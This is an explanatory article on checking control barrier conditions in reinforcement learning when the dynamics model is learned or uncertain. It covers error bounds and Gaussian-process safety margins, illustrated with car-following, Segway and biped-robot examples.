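# Checking barrier conditions with learned or uncertain dynamics models in reinforcement learning

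## What is a barrier condition, and why does it need a model of the dynamics?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by trial and error. The agent observes the state of the system, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward. Errors do little harm in a simulator, but on a robot or a car they can break the machine or hurt someone.

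A barrier condition is a test from control theory that a controller applies to each action before taking it, to check whether the next state will stay far enough from unsafe states. To predict the next state, the controller needs a mathematical model of how the system moves. For many systems no good model exists, and the agent has to learn one from the same trials that the test is meant to keep safe.

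### The safe set and the per-step test

The safe set is the set of states that the system may occupy. A barrier function h assigns each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car that must stay at least 10 metres behind the car in front, h can be the gap in metres minus 10. At a gap of 30 metres h is 20, and at a gap of 8 metres h is −2, so the car is outside the safe set.

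What an engineer wants is forward invariance, meaning that a system which starts in the set never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety as exactly this property. Checking it directly would mean following every possible trajectory indefinitely. The barrier condition replaces that task with a test on a single step:

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ), with 0 < η ≤ 1

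Here xₜ is the state now and xₜ₊₁ the state one time step later. Two lines show why a system that passes the test at every step stays safe:

If h(xₜ) ≥ 0, then (1 − η) h(xₜ) ≥ 0, and so h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ 0.

Starting from h(x₀) ≥ 0 and repeating, h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(x₀) ≥ 0 for every t.

The constant η sets how quickly the remaining distance h may shrink. Suppose η is 0.2, a time step lasts one second, the car in front drives at 20 metres per second, and the following car chooses a speed u for the next second. At a gap of 30 metres, h is 20, so h must be at least 16 one second later. The next gap will be 30 + 20 − u, so the next h will be 40 − u, and the condition becomes u ≤ 24. The same arithmetic gives a limit of 21 metres per second at a gap of 15 metres, and 20 at a gap of 10 metres, which is the speed of the car in front. The following car can therefore keep getting closer, but more and more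 slowly, and the gap never falls below 10 metres.

With η = 1, the car could drive at 40 metres per second from a gap of 30 metres and reach the edge in one step. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a value of 1 as giving a permissive check that the system stays in the set, and values near 0 as producing early, damped intervention.

The same inequality also drives the system back towards the set if it has left. If h has fallen to −5, the condition with η = 0.2 requires h to be at least −4 at the next step, then at least −3.2, and so on towards zero. Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, since noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of a set that in theory it should never leave.

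### The continuous-time form and the reversed sign

Much of the theory treats time as continuous and assumes control-affine dynamics, in which the action enters linearly: the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. The function f describes how the system drifts when the action is zero, and g describes how the action pushes it. The barrier condition then takes this form:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

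The first term, L_f h, is the rate at which h would change through drift alone. The second, L_g h, is the change in that rate per unit of action, so multiplying it by the action and adding L_f h gives the total rate of change of h. The function α sets how fast h may fall. It is zero at zero and strictly increasing, so h may fall quickly deep inside the set but not at all on the edge. In the car example, L_f h is 20 because the gap would grow by 20 metres per second if the following car stood still. L_g h is −1. With α(h) = 0.2h and a gap of 30 metres, the condition is 20 − u + 4 ≥ 0, which again gives u ≤ 24.

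Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any point on its edge. Some later versions for controlled systems required h not to decrease anywhere in the set, which is needlessly strict because the car could never reduce its gap. With the α term, h can decrease inside the set, and the condition still agrees with Nagumo's where h is zero.

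In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how to derive the discrete form from the continuous one by following the fastest permitted decay of h over one sampling period. For α(h) = ah and a period Δt, this gives η = 1 − e^(−aΔt), or about 0.18 for a = 0.2 and one-second steps. The value is a little below 0.2 because a continuously updated controller keeps reducing speed as the gap closes, whereas the car in the example holds its speed for the full second. The discrete form suits RL, whose data arrive as triples of state, action and next state. However, it constrains the system only at the sampling instants, so Wang and colleagues advise engineers to consider what happens between them.

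Some papers reverse the sign and use a safety index φ, which is low when the system is safe. The safe set is then φ ≤ 0, and setting φ = −h converts between the two conventions. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) treats safety indices, barrier functions and the older potential functions of robotics as variants of one idea. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses the per-step condition φ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ max{0, φ(xₜ) − γΔt}. From inside the safe set, this permits any move that ends inside or on the edge, as η = 1 does. From outside, φ must fall by at least γΔt at each step until the system is back in the set, so the return takes a bounded number of steps. The sign also varies among papers that use h. For example, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists h ≤ 0 as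 the safe set in its table of notation.

### A safe state can still be a trap

A function can describe the permitted states correctly and still be useless for control. Suppose the following car controls its brakes and cannot choose its speed directly. The gap is 30 metres, so h is 20, but the car is closing at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second. The gap will shrink by 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres before the speeds match, and the car has only 20 metres to spare, so it will leave the safe set whatever it does. Wei and Liu use a similar case, a fast car still far behind another, to explain why a positive distance now does not guarantee a positive distance later.

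A control barrier function (CBF) excludes such traps by definition, because every safe state must have at least one available action that passes the barrier condition. For the braking car, one can define h as the gap minus 10 minus the braking distance, which is the closing speed squared, divided by 16. In the state above this new h is −5, so the trap no longer counts as safe. The 16 is twice the maximum deceleration, so a designer needs some knowledge of the dynamics to write down h, even before testing any action. Wang and colleagues point out that no universal formula for a CBF exists, and many methods that learn a model during RL take a valid h as given.

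### Predicting the next state

The barrier condition depends on the next state, xₜ₊₁, which the controller can measure only after it has acted, when it is too late to prevent a violation. The controller therefore needs a model to predict the next state for each candidate action. In the car example, the model was 30 + 20 − u, which assumes that the car in front will hold 20 metres per second and that a command of u metres per second will move the following car exactly u metres in one second.

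Engineers usually know something about a system and rarely everything. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, write this partial knowledge into the equation for the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)uₜ + d(xₜ)

The functions f and g form the nominal model, the approximate dynamics known before learning. In discrete time they give the next state, rather than a rate of change as in the continuous-time form. The term d is the residual, the difference between the true dynamics and the nominal model. For example, if a robot's nominal model ignores friction, the residual includes the effect of friction. In Cheng and colleagues' traffic simulation, one of their tests, the nominal model of the controlled car lacked a drag term proportional to speed.

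The learner can measure the residual after every step by subtracting the nominal prediction from the observed state. Suppose the car receives the command 24 on a slight downhill and travels 26 metres. The nominal model predicted a gap of 26 metres, but the true gap is 24, so the residual is −2 metres. The value of h is now 14, where the condition required 16, and the same error at the edge of the set would carry the car out of it. Such measurements are the training data for a learned model of d.

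### The safety filter

When a proposed action fails the test, the controller needs a replacement. A safety filter finds the permitted action closest to the proposal by solving a small optimisation problem at each time step:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² over the available actions u, subject to the barrier condition

At a gap of 30 metres, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 22 metres per second unchanged but reduces 27 to 24. The filter's optimization problem has a quadratic objective, so it is a quadratic program if all the constraints are linear in u. Computers can solve such programs fast enough to do so in every control cycle.

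Control-affine dynamics make the continuous-time constraint linear in the action u. The filter knows the current state, so L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are fixed numbers or vectors, and u appears only once, multiplied by L_g h. The permitted actions therefore form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and the filter projects the proposal onto it. Wang and colleagues show that this projection has a closed form when the action has no limits. The filter divides the amount by which the proposal misses the condition by the squared length of L_g h, then adds that multiple of L_g h to the proposal. A proposal of 27 metres per second gives 20 − 27 + 4 = −3, so it misses by 3. The squared length is 1, so the filter lowers the proposal by 3 metres per second.

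Discrete time is less forgiving. There the filter has to evaluate h at the predicted next state, and a curved h bends the constraint even if the dynamics are control-affine. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting problem as generally nonconvex, which means that a solver can settle on an answer that is not the best one, or struggle to find any. Cheng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting h to the affine form pᵀx + q, with p a fixed vector and q a fixed number. The condition is then

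pᵀf(xₜ) + pᵀg(xₜ)uₜ + pᵀd(xₜ) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ)

and it is linear in uₜ, since the residual depends on the state alone. Several such constraints together can describe a safe set with flat sides. The price is a limited choice of shapes for the set and of forms for the model. If a general neural network predicts the next state from the state and the action together, the permitted actions may form a non-convex region, as Wei and Liu note, and a quadratic program can no longer represent the problem exactly.

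### What reinforcement learning adds

A safety filter works with any controller, including one that an engineer designed by hand and understands well, but an RL policy is harder to filter. The policy typically samples its actions from a distribution to find out which ones lead to high reward, and some of these actions will never have been tried in that state. The filter has to check them with whatever model it has at the time.

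*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) separates methods that produce a safe policy only once training has converged from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. A barrier condition can keep every intermediate policy safe, but only if the filter works from the first step of training, when the learner has the least data. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that such methods need substantial prior knowledge about the environment. A barrier condition is also stricter than a limit on expected total cost, the more common constraint in safe RL, because a policy can meet such a limit on average and still crash occasionally.

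The data also shift during training, because the states the agent visits depend on its policy, and the policy keeps changing. In the first hours the car might keep gaps of 25 to 40 metres, and a model fitted to those hours would predict well at those distances. If saving fuel increases the reward, the policy may then learn to drive closer behind the other car, where air resistance is lower, and start to propose gaps of 12 metres. The model now has to predict how the car behaves in another car's slipstream, from data that contain no examples of it. A low average error on past data is little evidence that such predictions are accurate.

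The learner therefore needs to estimate how wrong its model may be in a given state, and it needs to treat two kinds of error differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it. Noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the system itself, which more data cannot reduce. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) separates the two using a hypothetical best possible deterministic model. Noise is the difference between a measurement and that model's prediction. The difference between that model and the nominal one is error that a learner could remove.

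Suppose the car on the downhill travels on average 2 metres farther than commanded, with a scatter of 0.3 metres from one second to the next. Repeated measurements will improve the estimate of that average but won't reduce the scatter. In the slipstream, where the car has never been, the learner does not yet know whether the average error is 2 metres or 5. A safety margin has to allow for both kinds of error, but only the epistemic part, the uncertainty about the average, can shrink with training. Cheng and colleagues estimate this part with a Gaussian process, a regression method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

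The dividing line depends partly on the modeller, as *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) points out for dynamical systems in general. Gusts of wind are noise to a model that has no information about the wind. If the car has a wind sensor and the model takes its reading as an input, the learner can predict part of the scatter that the gusts cause.

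## What happens to a per-step safety guarantee when the model is wrong?

A safety filter checks an action using its model's prediction, which can be wrong. On the downhill, one such error left h at 14 instead of 16, which did no harm because the car was still far inside its safe set. But the slope pushes the car forward every second, so a filter whose model omits the slope keeps repeating the error.

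### From a one-step error to a larger set

Write ĥₜ₊₁ for the predicted value of h at the next state. The filter makes sure that ĥₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)hₜ. Suppose the prediction is never more than e too high, so that the true value satisfies hₜ₊₁ ≥ ĥₜ₊₁ − e. Together the two inequalities give

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)hₜ − e

Adding e/η to both sides and collecting terms gives

hₜ₊₁ + e/η ≥ (1 − η)(hₜ + e/η)

This is the original barrier condition with h + e/η in place of h. A system that starts with h ≥ −e/η therefore stays there, but the condition no longer guarantees that it stays in the smaller set h ≥ 0. Cheng and colleagues prove a lemma with the same algebra, but their e is a slack variable that relaxes the condition when no available action meets it.

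With η = 0.1 and e = 0.02, the larger set is h ≥ −0.2, so h can fall below zero by ten times the one-step error. If the system starts on the edge of the safe set and every prediction is too high by the full 0.02, h falls to −0.02, then −0.038, then −0.0542, and is about −0.13 after ten steps. The decline slows because the condition requires h to recover once it is negative. At h = −0.2, the required rise is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per step, which exactly cancels the error.

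For the car, η was 0.2 and the error was 2 metres, so the bound is h ≥ −10, which allows the gap to shrink to zero. On a long enough slope, a policy that always asks for more speed would bring the car to that limit, where the filter commands 18 metres per second, the car travels at 20, and its bumper touches the car in front.

The bound depends heavily on η. Setting η to 0, which the definition excludes, would rule out any predicted fall in h but would never require h to recover. The errors would then add up linearly, giving hₜ ≥ h₀ − te, so h could be 2 below its starting value after 100 steps and could keep falling without limit. With η = 1, the inequality reduces to hₜ₊₁ ≥ −e, whatever the previous value of h, so h can fall at most 0.02 below zero, the boundary of the safe set.

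η = 1 gives the best bound, but it lets a system that starts at h = 1 cross the edge of the safe set on the first step. With η = 0.1 and the same start, the lower bound on h stays positive for 17 steps, which gives the controller some time to detect that its predictions are wrong.

An engineer who knows e can use the bound in two ways. One is to place the boundary h = 0 inside the real limit. For example, if the gap must never fall below 10 metres and the bound allows h to reach −10, then h should be the gap minus 20. The other is to tighten the test to ĥₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)hₜ + e. The true value then satisfies the original condition, but the filter permits fewer actions. Both methods depend on e holding at every state in the set, and on the filter finding an action that passes its test at each of those states.

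A model usually predicts the state, so its error has to be converted into an error in h. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for controllers designed on a learned model that compresses the state into fewer variables. The paper multiplies the largest error in the predicted next state by a Lipschitz constant, the most that h can change per unit of change in the state. The product serves as e, and the invariant set has the same form as above. The paper's theorem also requires the larger set to lie within the truly safe states.

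How a model error converts into an error in h can matter more than the size of the model error. In the braking car example, h contains the squared closing speed. If the model predicts the closing speed 0.4 metres per second too low, h comes out about 0.2 too high at a closing speed of 4 metres per second and about 1 too high at 20. A training loss that weights both speed errors equally does not reflect this difference. A low loss also does not give the worst-case error. In their experiments, Lutkus and colleagues train the model by minimising squared errors averaged over a data set, whereas the theorem needs the largest error over a whole region.

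### Input-to-state and projection-to-state safety

Control theorists had a continuous-time version of this result before they applied it to learned models. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) consider a controller that keeps a set invariant when no disturbance d is added to its actions. They call the set input-to-state safe if, with the disturbance, a slightly larger set remains invariant, and the enlargement depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero as that disturbance does. The idea follows input-to-state stability, an older theory of how far disturbances push a system from its resting point. Kolathaya and Ames credit earlier researchers with a version for avoiding unsafe regions. They write that engineers were already adding buffers to their safety limits but had no way to calculate how large the buffers should be.

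For the barrier condition with α(h) = ah, the larger set is h ≥ −δ/a, where δ is the most by which the disturbance can lower the rate of change of h. This is the e/η bound in another form. If η is the per-step value that corresponds to a, a rate error of δ adds up to e = δη/a over one sampling period, so e/η = δ/a. A faster control loop therefore does not worsen the bound, because halving the time step roughly halves both η and the error per step.

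A valid barrier function does not by itself make a controller degrade this gently. Kolathaya and Ames give the system ẋ = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. The action u = 0 keeps it safe, since x then decays towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the action when x is 2, solving the equation shows that x reaches infinity in about 0.7 units of time. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so it lowers h faster as x grows, and no single δ covers every state. Kolathaya and Ames fix this by adding L_g h, which is −x² here, to the action. With this controller, x never exceeds 2 plus a quarter of the squared disturbance, or 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

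A learned model of the car may be badly wrong about engine temperature without affecting the gap, so the size of the disturbance in the full state is an awkward measure of the model's error. In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) therefore measure the error only where it enters the barrier condition. Their projected disturbance is the difference between the true and predicted rates of change of h. A system is projection-to-state safe if the enlargement of the set depends only on the largest value of this difference. For α(h) = ah, the larger set is again h ≥ −δ/a, but δ is now the learned model's worst error in predicting the rate of change of h. Reducing that error brings the guaranteed set closer to the original one.

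Taylor and colleagues tested this on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing platform. In simulation it had to stay within one metre of its starting point, and on the real machine it had to stay within a range of pitch angles and pitch rates. In both cases the learned model lowered the worst prediction error and so raised the lower bound on h. However, they measured that error along the trajectory after the run, so the resulting bound describes a completed run. They leave estimating the worst error from data to future work. Their definitions also put no limit on the size of the action. Research on limited actions continues, for example in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026).

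All of these bounds assume that the error has a maximum size and may reach it at every step. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) object to both assumptions in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. The first fails for Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. In their example, the controller sets the next state directly, noise with standard deviation 1 is added, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Even the best action fails with a probability of at least 30 per cent at each step, so safety cannot be guaranteed for all time. They argue that even when the error is bounded, planning for the largest error at every step is too cautious, because real disturbances are rarely at their worst step after step. They instead use the distribution of the disturbance to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

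The second objection is stronger for noise than for model error. Gusts of wind push the car both ways and partly cancel out, but an unmodelled slope pushes it the same way every second. Similarly, a model that is wrong in some state errs in the same direction each time the system returns there. The worst case over many steps is quite realistic for errors like these.

### Four sources of error

The single number e hides differences that matter to a learner. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, write the true rate of change of h as the nominal prediction plus two corrections:

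ḣ(x, u) = predicted ḣ(x, u) + b(x) + c(x)ᵀu

The term b is the error in the drift. It depends on the state but not on the action, like the slope that adds 2 metres to every second of driving. The term c is the error in the effect of the action. If the car's throttle delivers 10 per cent more speed than the command, the error is 2.4 metres at a command of 24 and 1.8 metres at 18. Larger corrections then bring larger errors, and if the model has the sign of the effect wrong, the filter pushes the system towards the edge instead of away from it. The residual d(x) of Cheng and colleagues has no such term. It can represent the slope, but for the throttle it can only learn an average over the commands that the car received in that state.

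A third error lies in the barrier function. The braking car's h is calculated for brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second each second, but on a wet road they may slow it by only 5. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 36 metres, h is 36 − 10 − 25 = 1, so the state counts as safe. Yet the car now needs 40 metres to match speeds, and it will hit the car in front. Learning the dynamics does not correct h. A model that has learned the true braking strength will correctly predict that h falls by 7.5 per second even under full braking, while the condition with α(h) = 0.2h allows a fall of only 0.2. The filter, which previously approved an action that failed, now finds no action to approve, so someone has to design a new h to keep the car safe.

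Taylor and colleagues (2019) rule this case out by assuming that every control barrier function for the nominal model is also one for the true system. They argue that this follows if the real system can do as much with its actions as the model can. The assumption is mild when actions have no limits, because a larger command can then compensate for a weak brake. Real brakes have limited force, so for them the assumption is a substantial claim about the hardware.

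The fourth error comes from sampling, since h can dip below zero between two time steps even if the model predicts both perfectly.

### Why filtered actions find the model's errors

A model that is accurate on most actions can still cause many violations, because a safety filter moves the actions it rejects to the limit of what the model predicts is safe. At a gap of 30 metres, a proposal of 22 metres per second passes with 2 metres to spare, and on the downhill slope h still ends at 16, exactly what the condition requires. The filter lowers a proposal of 27 only to the limit of 24, where the predicted h equals the required value. Any optimistic error, one that puts the predicted h above the true one, then breaks the condition. If the model's errors are as often too high as too low, about half of the corrected actions will break it.

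The policy adds to the problem because, in many tasks, the highest reward lies near the edge of the safe set, as it does for a car that saves fuel in another's slipstream. A policy trained on such a task will repeatedly propose actions beyond the limit, and the filter will move each of them to the edge. The policy also learns which actions get through. Suppose ten actions each violate the condition by 1 metre, and the model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The filter has about a 16 per cent chance of approving each action, but about an 82 per cent chance of approving at least one. If that action earns a high reward, training will make it more frequent. The policy doesn't have to represent the model's error for this to happen, because the filter already blocks the actions whose safety the model underestimates and passes those whose safety it overestimates.

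The effect is weak when the reward itself keeps the system far from the safety boundary, as in balancing a pole upright. It is also weaker when the constraint is linear in the action, because the errors for different actions are then tied together, than when a neural network can be wrong about each action separately. The effect partly corrects itself, since every optimistic error that the policy exploits produces a measurement that contradicts the model, but that measurement arrives only after the violation.

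This argument is based on how filters work, and measuring the effect directly would require comparing the model's errors on filtered and unfiltered actions. Taylor and colleagues designed their 2019 method around a closely related problem, the shift in the data after every change of controller.

### Learning the residual without a margin

Taylor and colleagues alternate between experiments and model fitting. In each episode, the Segway runs under the current controller and records states, actions and values of h. Differentiating h numerically gives its true rate of change. Neural networks then use data from all episodes so far to learn the corrections b and c from the difference between this rate and the nominal prediction. The filter uses the corrected prediction as if it were exact. To limit how fast the behaviour changes, Taylor and colleagues blend the new controller with the original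 one, using weights they choose by hand to reflect their trust in the model.

In the simulation, the Segway's mass and electrical parameters differed by up to 15 per cent from those in the controller's model. The barrier function h limited the pitch angle and pitch rate. With the nominal model, the filter let h fall below zero twice. With learned corrections, it kept h positive after ten episodes. On a real Segway, the barrier function limited only the pitch rate, and the nominal filter violated this limit while the Segway followed a set velocity profile. After three episodes of data, the corrected filter kept h above zero on the same profile.

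The evidence consists of example runs, with no failure rate over many repetitions. Taylor and colleagues state that safety degrades if the learned prediction contains errors, but they give no bound on those errors. The method also does not guarantee safety during learning. On the real machine, all the training data came from the nominal filter, which violated the limit. Violations like this are acceptable for a pitch rate limit on a test platform, but not for a limit that protects a person. The controller behind the filter was hand-tuned, so the experiments did not test the learned model with a policy trained to maximize reward.

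*Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) uses RL for the estimation itself. The agent outputs 25 numbers that correct the terms of a quadratic program, which chooses the robot's movements. The agent's reward is higher the closer the corrected constraints come to the measured behaviour, with a penalty when the robot falls. The program contains two barrier conditions on the position of the swinging foot, contact-force limits that keep the other foot from slipping or lifting, and a stability condition that it may relax if necessary.

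The test was a simulation of RABBIT, a five-link, two-legged robot that moves in a plane, walking over randomly spaced stepping stones. Each step had to land within a 5-centimetre window. The simulated robot had twice the mass and inertia that the nominal model assumed. With the nominal model, the program missed a stone after 5.6 steps on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.64. Training took 133 episodes of ten steps each, at about 34 seconds of computing per episode. The corrected program then completed a 20-step run without missing a stone and kept the contact forces within their limits, on stones drawn from the same distribution as in training.

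Other tests show how closely the corrections fit the robot they were trained on. Choi and colleagues applied the trained corrections to a robot of normal mass, 32 kilograms, and loaded its torso with extra weight. The robot satisfied all its constraints with loads between 43 and 72 kilograms, which again made it at least twice as heavy as the model assumes. Choi and colleagues also trained on robots lighter than the model assumes. At 0.7 times the assumed mass and inertia, the method worked, although the nominal controller failed after a single step. At 0.5 times, the nominal controller failed after 0.06 seconds, which left the agent little to learn from, and the method failed too. They say the method's main drawback is that the nominal controller must work long enough to produce useful data.

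Training also does not guarantee that the quadratic program has a solution, though one was found far more often after training than before. The reward lowers the squared error along the walks the robot takes, but it does not bound the largest remaining error. Without that bound, nobody can say in advance how far past the edge of the next stone the foot might land.

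## How does a Gaussian process turn data into a safety margin?

Gaussian-process (GP) regression predicts the residual, a correction to the nominal model, along with a standard deviation that indicates how wrong the correction may be. The neural networks that Taylor and colleagues trained output only a correction. The GP's standard deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them. A safety filter can subtract a multiple of it from the predicted h, so that the filter restricts the agent most where data are scarce.

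### From a kernel to a prediction

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in this case over the functions that the residual d might be. An engineer specifies it before any data arrive by choosing a kernel κ(x, x′), the covariance between the residuals at two states x and x′. The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice:

κ(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The constant s is the standard deviation of the residual before any measurement. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the residuals at two states falls with the distance between them. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three.

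The process assumes that the residuals at any finite list of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. Suppose the learner has measured residuals y = (y₁, …, y_N) at N states, each with noise of standard deviation σₙ, and wants the residual at a new state x. If the expected residual before any data is zero, the usual rule for conditioning a Gaussian distribution gives its mean and variance:

μ(x) = κₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

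σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − κₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹κₓ

The N × N matrix K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured states, the vector κₓ contains those between x and each measured state, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at s², and measurements near x lower it. With a single measurement y₁ at x₁, no matrices remain:

μ(x) = κ(x, x₁)y₁ / (s² + σₙ²)

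σ²(x) = s² − κ(x, x₁)² / (s² + σₙ²)

Suppose the car's residual depends only on the gap, with s = 2 metres, ℓ = 5 metres and σₙ = 0.3 metres. The car has made one measurement, a residual of −2 metres at a gap of 30 metres. At that gap the mean is 4 × (−2)/4.09 = −1.96 metres and the variance is 4 − 16/4.09 = 0.088, so the standard deviation falls from 2 metres to 0.30 metres. At a gap of 25 metres, one length scale away, the kernel value is 2.43, which gives a mean of −1.19 metres and a standard deviation of 1.60 metres. At a gap of 12 metres the measurement has almost no effect, so the mean is still about 0 and the standard deviation about 2 metres.

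A second measurement, −1 metre at a gap of 20 metres, puts data on both sides of 25 metres. The mean at 25 metres becomes −1.57 metres and the standard deviation falls to 1.21 metres.

The variance formula does not include the measured values y, so if the second measurement had been +15 metres, the standard deviation at 25 metres would still be 1.21, even though such a jump is a reason to doubt the model. The jump can widen the margin only if the learner refits s, ℓ and σₙ, usually by choosing the values that make the data most probable.

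The length scale matters just as much. With ℓ = 50 metres, the Gaussian process uses the single measurement at 30 metres to predict a residual of −1.83 metres at a gap of 12 metres. The standard deviation of that prediction is only 0.75 metres, even though the car has never entered the slipstream.

The formula also covers only epistemic uncertainty, which is enough for the filter if the scatter of 0.3 metres is sensor error. If the scatter instead comes from gusts moving the car, its variance must be added to the formula's, and the standard deviation of the car's next position at a gap of 30 metres is √(0.088 + 0.09) = 0.42 metres.

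### Subtracting the margin

Cheng and colleagues fit a GP to each component of the residual and assume that, with probability 1 − δ, the true value lies within k standard deviations of the mean:

μᵢ(x) − kσᵢ(x) ≤ dᵢ(x) ≤ μᵢ(x) + kσᵢ(x)

For an affine barrier function h(x) = pᵀx + q, the residual enters the barrier condition only through pᵀd(x). This sum is lowest when dᵢ is at the bottom of its interval wherever pᵢ is positive, and at the top wherever pᵢ is negative. Therefore

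pᵀd(x) ≥ pᵀμ(x) − k|p|ᵀσ(x)

where |p| contains the absolute values of the entries of p. Putting this lower bound in place of the unknown pᵀd(x) gives the tightened condition:

pᵀf(x) + pᵀg(x)u + pᵀμ(x) − k|p|ᵀσ(x) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(x)

If the intervals hold, any action that passes this test also passes the original one. The margin k|p|ᵀσ(x) does not depend on the action u, so the condition stays linear in u and the filter is still a quadratic program.

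For the car, p is 1 and q is −10. With η = 0.2, k = 2 and the single measurement at 30 metres, the filter sets these speed limits:

| Gap (m) | Mean residual (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Limit from nominal model (m/s) | Limit with mean only (m/s) | Limit with mean and margin (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −1.96 | 0.30 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| 25 | −1.19 | 1.60 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 16.4 |

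If the slope adds exactly 2 metres, the true limit at a gap of 30 metres is 22 metres per second. Using the mean alone gives a limit of 22.04, which is slightly too high because the formula shrinks every prediction a little towards zero. The margin more than covers the difference. At a gap of 12 metres, where the car has no data, the margin lowers the limit by 4 metres per second.

Cheng and colleagues equate a multiplier of k = 2 with 95 per cent confidence. That is about right for a single Gaussian prediction, but a guarantee that covers all states at once requires a far larger k.

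### Learning the whole model or a single number

The term |p|ᵀσ(x) assumes that all components of the residual take their worst-case values at the same time. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 1.8 times its speed, so h is the gap minus 1.8 times the speed. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for the gap and 0.2 for the speed, the margin is k(0.1 + 1.8 × 0.2) = 0.46k. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of their combined effect on h is only √(0.1² + 0.36²) = 0.37.

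A learner can avoid this slack by modelling only the error in the predicted rate of change of h. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) do this in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*. Like Taylor and colleagues, they learn from the difference between the measured rate of change of h and the nominal prediction. They fit a single GP to these differences, however many state variables there are, and its standard deviation applies directly to the barrier condition.

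The training data are now specific to one barrier function. If an engineer changes the limit from 1.8 seconds of headway to 2.5, the learner has to recompute every training value from the stored states and refit the GP. A model of the full dynamics works with any barrier function, and an agent can also use it to simulate trajectories for training its policy. Computing a rate over a short interval also amplifies sensor noise. With measurements 0.02 seconds apart, an error of 1 centimetre in the gap becomes an error of 0.5 metres per second in its rate of change.

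### When the effect of the action is uncertain

If a car's throttle delivers more speed than commanded, the model's error depends on the action u, so the safety margin must too. The error in the rate of change of h is then b(x) + c(x)ᵀu, where b(x) is the error from the drift and c(x)ᵀu is the error from the action. The learner measures only the sum of these two terms.

Suppose there is one action, and b and c have independent GPs with kernels κ_b and κ_c. The covariance between the total error at (x, u) and at (x′, u′) is then

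κ_b(x, x′) + u u′ κ_c(x, x′)

For several actions, write v = (1, u) for the vector that contains a 1 followed by the actions. The kernel becomes

vᵀ diag(κ₁(x, x′), …, κₘ₊₁(x, x′)) v′

where m is the number of actions. Castañeda and colleagues call this the affine dot product kernel. Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProBF*, derive the same kernel by placing GPs on b and c. Inserting it into the general formulas gives a mean that is linear in v and a variance that is quadratic in v:

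μ(x, u) = m(x)ᵀv and σ²(x, u) = vᵀC(x)v

The vector m(x) and the matrix C(x) depend on the data and the state but not on the action. In the car example, before any data, b has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second and c has a standard deviation of 0.1. The car then measures an error of −2 metres per second at a command of 20, with the same noise of 0.3. In the same state, the standard deviation of the next prediction is 0.30 at a command of 20, 0.74 at 10, 0.80 at 30 and 1.42 at 0.

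One measurement isn't enough to tell how much of the error comes from the slope and how much from the throttle, and the posterior mean assigns half to each. The split hardly matters for commands near 20, because b and c have to add up to what the car measured. It matters more for commands far from 20, so the margin grows with the distance from actions the car has tried. The car may have the least data on hard braking, which is the action a filter needs most in an emergency.

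The tightened condition is now

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + m(x)ᵀv + α(h(x)) ≥ k‖G(x)v‖

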